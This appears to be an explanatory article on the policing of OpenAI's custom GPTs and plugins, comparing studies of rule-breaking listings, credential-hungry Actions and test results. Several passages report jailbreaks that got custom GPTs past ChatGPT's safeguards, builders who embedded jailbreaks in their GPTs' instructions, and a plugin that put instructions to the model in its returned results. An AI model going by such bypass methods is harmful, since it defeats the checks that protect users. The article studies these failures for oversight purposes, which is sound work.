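### From the end of the old plugins to the end of GPTs

The store for the 2023 plugins had closed to users by April 2024, which left GPTs with Actions as the replacement.

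The separate rules for GPTs lasted until 29 October 2025, when OpenAI introduced a single set for all its products, according to the changelog of its usage policies. The current version, which took effect on 20 November 2026, contains no ban on romantic companions for adults or on profane names. The flat ban on GPTs that give tailored advice requiring a license is also gone, since the current version allows such tools if a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

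The same version requires customers to get OpenAI's approval in advance for national security and law enforcement work. Companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models also need advance approval.

OpenAI has also gone back to approving apps before listing them, in the directory for its new plugins. Many of these connect to outside services through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of giving a model access to tools. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describe how a developer gets one listed:

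1. The developer verifies their identity or their business.
2. OpenAI's submission portal scans the server and saves a copy of its tool definitions, which tell the model what each tool does and what data it needs.
3. The developer supplies test prompts with the expected responses, a privacy policy and, if the service needs a login, a working demo account.
4. OpenAI approves or rejects the plugin after automated scans or manual review. A rejected developer learns which checks failed and can resubmit or appeal.
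5. The developer publishes the approved plugin. People can find it by searching for its name or using a direct link, but OpenAI promotes only a few.

The phrase "automated scans or manual review" does not make clear whether a person looked at every plugin. OpenAI had to approve a plugin before the public could find it, but it did not apply this rule to GPTs.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* settle several arguments developers had in 2023. Plugins may not serve advertisements. They may not ask for the full conversation history, which rules out the to-do app that secretly collects users' chats. The guidelines replace the sweeping ban on steering the model with narrower bans, such as those on telling it to prefer one plugin over others or to override safeguards. Developers are now supposed to explain when the model should use a tool, without making the conditions too broad.

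The new system also handles changes after approval better. OpenAI periodically compares the server's tools with the published definitions. If the developer of a to-do plugin adds a tool for sharing lists, users get it only after it passes automated checks. If the developer rewrites an existing tool's description, the old one stays in use until the new one passes.

The server's code remains a weak point because developers can change it, and the results it returns, without a new submission as long as the published definitions still fit. Expedia's 2023 plugin put its instructions to ChatGPT in the results its server returned. A developer who did the same today might be breaking the guidelines, but the comparison of tool definitions wouldn't reveal it.

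OpenAI is now retiring GPTs and moving builders to these plugins. Personal accounts had already lost the ability to create or publish GPTs by 18 August 2026, as a dated note in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026) shows. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) announced the wider plan on 11 September, with migration for affected Enterprise customers planned from 22 September. The retirement covers every type of ChatGPT account, but the dates differ:

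| Account or workspace | Can it create new GPTs? | When do its existing GPTs retire? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal (Free, Go, Plus, Pro) | No | See the notice for the account; they remain usable for now |
| Affected Enterprise workspaces | No, since 26 October 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| Enterprise workspaces with an approved deferral | No, since 26 October 2026, if affected by the cutoff | 11 February 2027 |
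| FedRAMP workspaces, which meet US government security requirements for cloud services | Yes | 11 February 2027 |
| Business and Edu | Depends on the workspace's settings and permissions | See the notice for the workspace |

OpenAI warned in September that the dates could change. Once a builder has migrated a GPT, the original becomes read-only. Some builders worry about who will be able to use the replacements, and an OpenAI Developer Forum thread on the subject had 112 replies by 18 November. A company can keep a migrated plugin within its own workspace, but builders must submit a plugin for review before offering it to the public.

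## What counted as a violation, and how common violations were

Estimates of how many GPTs broke OpenAI's rules range from under 1% to well over half. Much of the gap comes from the word "violation", which journalists and researchers have used for three different things:

- **A listing that breaks a rule.** A GPT's name or description might offer essays that no cheating detector will catch.
- **A GPT that breaks a rule when someone tests it.** A GPT for summarizing documents might write a student's entire essay on request, although nothing in its listing suggests this.
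- **An underlying model that does the same without customization.** If ordinary ChatGPT also writes the essay, the builder of the document GPT hasn't added the problem.

A reviewer can find violations in a GPT's listing by reading it, but has to test the GPT to find violations in its behavior. Removing the GPT achieves little if ChatGPT itself behaves the same way.

### What journalists found

Journalists mostly reported rule-breaking listings that anyone could find with the store's search box, starting with companion bots. *GPTracker* (Shen, Shen et al., 2025) reports that GPTs breaking the rules appeared within two days of the store's opening, and cites a Quartz report that girlfriend bots were flooding it. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, also found several by searching for "girlfriend" and many more by searching for "sweetheart". These bots could be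 found with a one-word search, although OpenAI told Futurism that it removed violating GPTs as it saw them.

OpenAI also banned political campaigning. In January 2024 it suspended the account of Delphi, a startup that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. OpenAI cited its bans on campaigning and on impersonating people without consent. The bot used OpenAI's API and was not a GPT.

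Two months later, the store still had political chatbots, according to the 24 March update of The Decoder's *OpenAI GPT Store has a problem with political chatbots and spam* (2024). After repeated inquiries, OpenAI pointed to its new review system and to user reports. This may be consistent with its treatment of the Phillips bot, which imitated a candidate during his campaign, because a GPT can discuss politics without campaigning.

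A broader TechCrunch survey, published on 20 March 2024, described the store as "flooded with bizarre, potentially copyright-infringing GPTs" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Chatbot Store is Filling Up With Spam*). MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's GPT Store flooded with copyright infringing, Elon Musk wannabe spammy AI* gives examples including an "Iron Man" GPT, a "Mickey Mouse" GPT and imitations of Elon Musk. Business Today's *OpenAI's chatbot store struggling with spam and GPTs that go against rules* (2024) notes that US law might not hold OpenAI liable for copyright infringement but required it to remove infringing material on request. That gave OpenAI more reason to answer complaints than to look for such GPTs itself.

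TechCrunch also found GPTs that promised to hide AI-written text from the detectors that schools use. One of them, Humanizer Pro, ranked second in the store's Writing category, according to *A report exposes policy violations in OpenAI's GPT Store*. Other GPTs claimed to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. Some succeeded, but they had stopped working by the time that summary appeared.

Humanizer Pro ranked near the top of a list that OpenAI published, which is more worrying than its existence, since OpenAI could easily miss an obscure GPT among hundreds of thousands. It is less certain that Humanizer Pro broke the rules, because although a student could use it to cheat, a copywriter might only want text that sounds less mechanical.

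### Counting bad listings

In the spring of 2024, Su and colleagues made an early attempt to count violations. They picked 1,000 GPTs and found that eight (0.8%) offered a prohibited service. Two were virtual girlfriends and two involved gambling. The others were a Mickey Mouse GPT, an academic paper writer, a vulgar chatbot and "Anti-Communist GPT". The last is doubtful, since a political opinion is not the same as campaigning.

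The researchers mainly wanted to test whether attackers could extract files and instructions from GPTs, so instead of sampling at random, they favored GPTs that could analyze data, run code or handle files. Companion GPTs need none of these features, so they may have made up a smaller share of the sample than of the store.

Shen and colleagues covered far more of the store. They searched it for 10,000 common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions against a list of prohibited uses. Two of the researchers then read the 3,166 GPTs with high scores and counted a GPT as a violation only if both thought it broke a rule. They counted 2,051, or 0.27% of the GPTs collected.

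The largest group, 710 GPTs, involved illegal activity. Another 544 involved fraud, a category that included academic dishonesty, and many of these were advertised as able to defeat AI detectors. One builder made 97 such GPTs in four hours on the day after the store opened.

The true share of GPTs that broke the rules was probably higher than 0.27%. The researchers' list had no category for copyright or for romance without sexual content, so it would have missed many of the GPTs that journalists complained about. The model also missed at least four violations, which the researchers found by searching the GPTs it had passed for "jailbreak". They found no violations in a random sample of 120 passed GPTs, but a sample of that size can't rule out a violation rate of up to about 2.5%.

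GPTs whose listings violated the rules also didn't always produce prohibited content. Shen and colleagues tested 1,314 of the GPTs they had identified by asking them the questions their builders suggested. Among GPTs that used no tools, those in the illegal activity category answered 77% of the time, and those in the hate speech category 46%. ChatGPT's safeguards evidently still blocked what many builders had advertised.

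Other GPTs had listings that looked harmless but displayed dangerous links. Shen and colleagues found 446 GPTs showing websites that at least four security companies had flagged as malicious. One builder made 21 GPTs on subjects such as cryptocurrency, with arrows in the descriptions pointing users to a link to a suspected phishing site. OpenAI's verification of a builder's website did not show that the site was safe.

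In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced their hand count with an automated one, based on a new collection of 722,349 GPTs. They report 2,800 political cases, 1,659 involving gambling, 1,573 with adult content and smaller numbers in three other categories. These figures are hard to use because the paper does not give the number of GPTs checked for policy violations. Its example keywords also include "democracy" and "medical treatment", which suggests that some of the cases merely concerned a sensitive subject. The researchers report that 2,000 manual checks found no errors, which is surprising for such a subjective task, since Shen and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed about roughly one GPT in seven.

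### What Actions collected

For *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) collected 119,274 GPTs in May 2024, mostly through unofficial directories, along with the 4,592 Actions in those GPTs. They used a language model to sort the data requested in the Actions' specifications into 145 types. In a manual check, the model's choice was correct about 92% of the time.

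OpenAI prohibited GPTs from collecting passwords and API keys. Wu and colleagues found that 9.1% of GPTs with Actions requested such credentials. GPTs with Actions made up only 4.6% of the total, so this was roughly 500 GPTs, or 0.4% of all those collected. Most requested API keys or access tokens. Only 0.7% of the GPTs with Actions, or around 40, requested passwords.

One of these was Cax TaskPal, a task management assistant. It asked for the user's name and password, saying it needed them for OAuth, although OAuth normally makes it unnecessary to share them. A reviewer who read the specification could have caught the request without running the GPT.

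Wu and colleagues also compared the Actions with their privacy policies. Only 5.8% of Actions disclosed all the data they collected, though nearly half disclosed more than half of it. The paper's summary describes the disclosures behind the 5.8% figure as clear, but the detailed results also count vague ones, such as a general reference to "user data". However, the 5.8% may be too low, because about 13% of the missing or contradictory disclosures reported by the researchers' software were errors, and one such error was enough to exclude an Action that had disclosed everything.

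Some of the privacy policies were of little use to users. Among Actions whose policy appeared at least four times in the collection, 27% linked to an empty page and 5% linked to OpenAI's own privacy policy. In a smaller study, *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025), researchers could open the privacy policies for 92 of 109 outside services. One GPT had a placeholder address at example.com. Dead legal links had also been common among plugins.

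### What GPTs did when researchers tested them

The 58.7% figure comes from the December 2025 version of *Towards Safer Chatbots*, by Rodriguez and colleagues. They tested GPTs against three rules, which ban romantic companions, academic dishonesty and compromising other people's privacy. They found GPTs to test by searching the store for related words, such as "girlfriend" and "sex" for the first rule, "homework" and "exam" for the second, and "hacker" and "coding" for the third. They were able to test 782 GPTs.

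A language model wrote five prompts for each GPT, based on its title and description. Each prompt asked directly for something prohibited, such as how to make a tool that monitors someone online without their consent. The same model judged the replies. A GPT failed if even one reply broke the rule, and 459 failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic GPTs and 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs.

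The automated judge seems fairly reliable, although the evidence is thin. Its labels matched those of the only human labeler on about 39 of 40 replies. There are stronger reasons to be careful with the result.

A GPT could easily fail the test, because one bad reply to any of the five prompts was enough. A GPT that gave a bad reply to one prompt in six, at random, would fail about 60% of the time. This standard suited the researchers' purpose, which was to find out whether a GPT could produce prohibited content at all, but the results don't show how often users would encounter any.

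The researchers also had to expand OpenAI's short rules into detailed criteria, some of which were stricter than the originals. OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to" romantic companionship, but the researchers' criteria prohibited any romantic role-play, so a GPT for relationship advice could violate them with a single romantic role-play. Writing an essay on request counted as academic dishonesty if the essay appeared to be for submission, although the judge couldn't verify how the user would use it.

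Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI thanked them for the assessment and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which the researchers considered unfeasible for so many GPTs. Two weeks after that exchange, seven of the GPTs had disappeared, including ones that simulated romantic partners or helped students cheat.

By contrast, Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone by 25 September. OpenAI could therefore handle a large batch of reports. It may have acted faster here because a bad name or description is easy to confirm, while confirming bad behavior requires repeating a test. Removal didn't always last, because five builders made new versions of GPTs they had lost. One lost "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" around the end of July and published "Vortex GPT" on 3 August.

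### Why 0.8% and 58.7% can both be right

The main studies chose different GPTs and checked them for different things:

| Study | GPTs examined | What researchers looked for | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, 2024 | 1,000, chosen largely for their technical features | Prohibited services, found by hand | 0.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297, found with common English words | Prohibited uses in the name, description or suggested questions | 0.27% |
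| Wu and colleagues | About 5,500 with Actions | Requests for passwords, keys and other credentials | 9.1% |
| *Towards Safer Chatbots* | 782, found with words related to three rules | At least one bad reply to five prompts | 58.7% |

The violation rate a study reports depends heavily on which GPTs it tests. In a store with 1,000 GPTs, ten of them virtual girlfriends, a check of every GPT for companions would find that 1% break the rule, which is the rate for the whole store. If a tester instead searched for "girlfriend" and tested the ten results, the rate would be nearly 100%, but it would apply only to those results.

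The definition of a violation affects the measured rate just as much. In Su and colleagues' 2024 sample of 1,000 GPTs, only eight (0.8%) offered a prohibited service. But 773 (77.3%) produced content they should have refused when the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

The headline of OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* therefore mistakenly applies the 58.7% to GPTs in general. The 0.8% isn't a good estimate for the whole store either, because of how the researchers chose their sample. The best available figure for bad listings is Shen and colleagues' 0.27%, which is a minimum. None of these studies measured how often a typical GPT misbehaves in ordinary use.

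### How much came from the underlying model

Rodriguez and colleagues also gave the same prompts to ordinary ChatGPT. They could repeat the test for 688 of the GPTs, and the results with the GPT-4 model were as follows:

| | ChatGPT failed | ChatGPT passed |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT failed** | 348 | 34 |
| **GPT passed** | 14 | 292 |

Of the 382 GPTs that failed, 348 (91%) did so on prompts that ChatGPT also failed. Results with the newer GPT-4o were almost identical. The researchers conclude that most violations came from the underlying model and that customization mainly amplified them. Customization did have some effect, since chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 34 and 14.

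The conclusion is convincing for academic work. One of the most popular GPTs in the study was meant to search and summarize documents, but it wrote a complete university essay when asked. Its builder probably did nothing to cause this.

The comparison with ChatGPT is much less convincing for companion GPTs. OpenAI's rule concerned a GPT's purpose, and ChatGPT is not dedicated to romance even if it plays along when a user asks. The method also made a match more likely because the prompts came from each GPT's title and description, so a prompt written for a girlfriend GPT carried some of the builder's customization over to ChatGPT. One bad reply was enough to fail, so the test could not distinguish a model that flirted once from a GPT that did so constantly. The researchers observed that several romantic GPTs, unlike ChatGPT, were consistently affectionate or advertised outside companion services.

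Shen and colleagues give another example of customization affecting a response. One GPT suggested that users ask how to cross borders without legal permission, and it answered that question, while GPT-4o did not. The GPT's builder had put a well-known jailbreak in its instructions.

Reviewing GPTs one by one is a poor remedy for failures that come from the model. If OpenAI had removed the document GPT, its users could have requested the same essay from ChatGPT. Changing the model would have fixed the problem in ChatGPT and in every GPT. It would also have been fairer to builders, who could not reasonably be expected to prevent failures in OpenAI's own model.

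Individual review is more useful for problems that the builder adds, such as a phishing link, instructions to act as a girlfriend, or an Action that asks for passwords. Automated testing could help find some of these cheaply. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing the prompts and judging the replies for all 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents per GPT. At that rate, testing 3 million GPTs would cost less than $40,000, plus the cost of generating the replies.

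Shen and colleagues suggest comparing suspicious GPTs with the original model and looking for those that behave worse. In Rodriguez and colleagues' test, this would have left 34 of the 688 GPTs, few enough for people to examine individually. But it would have missed any companion GPT whose test prompts ChatGPT also failed, so OpenAI would still have had to read a GPT's instructions to find out what it was for.
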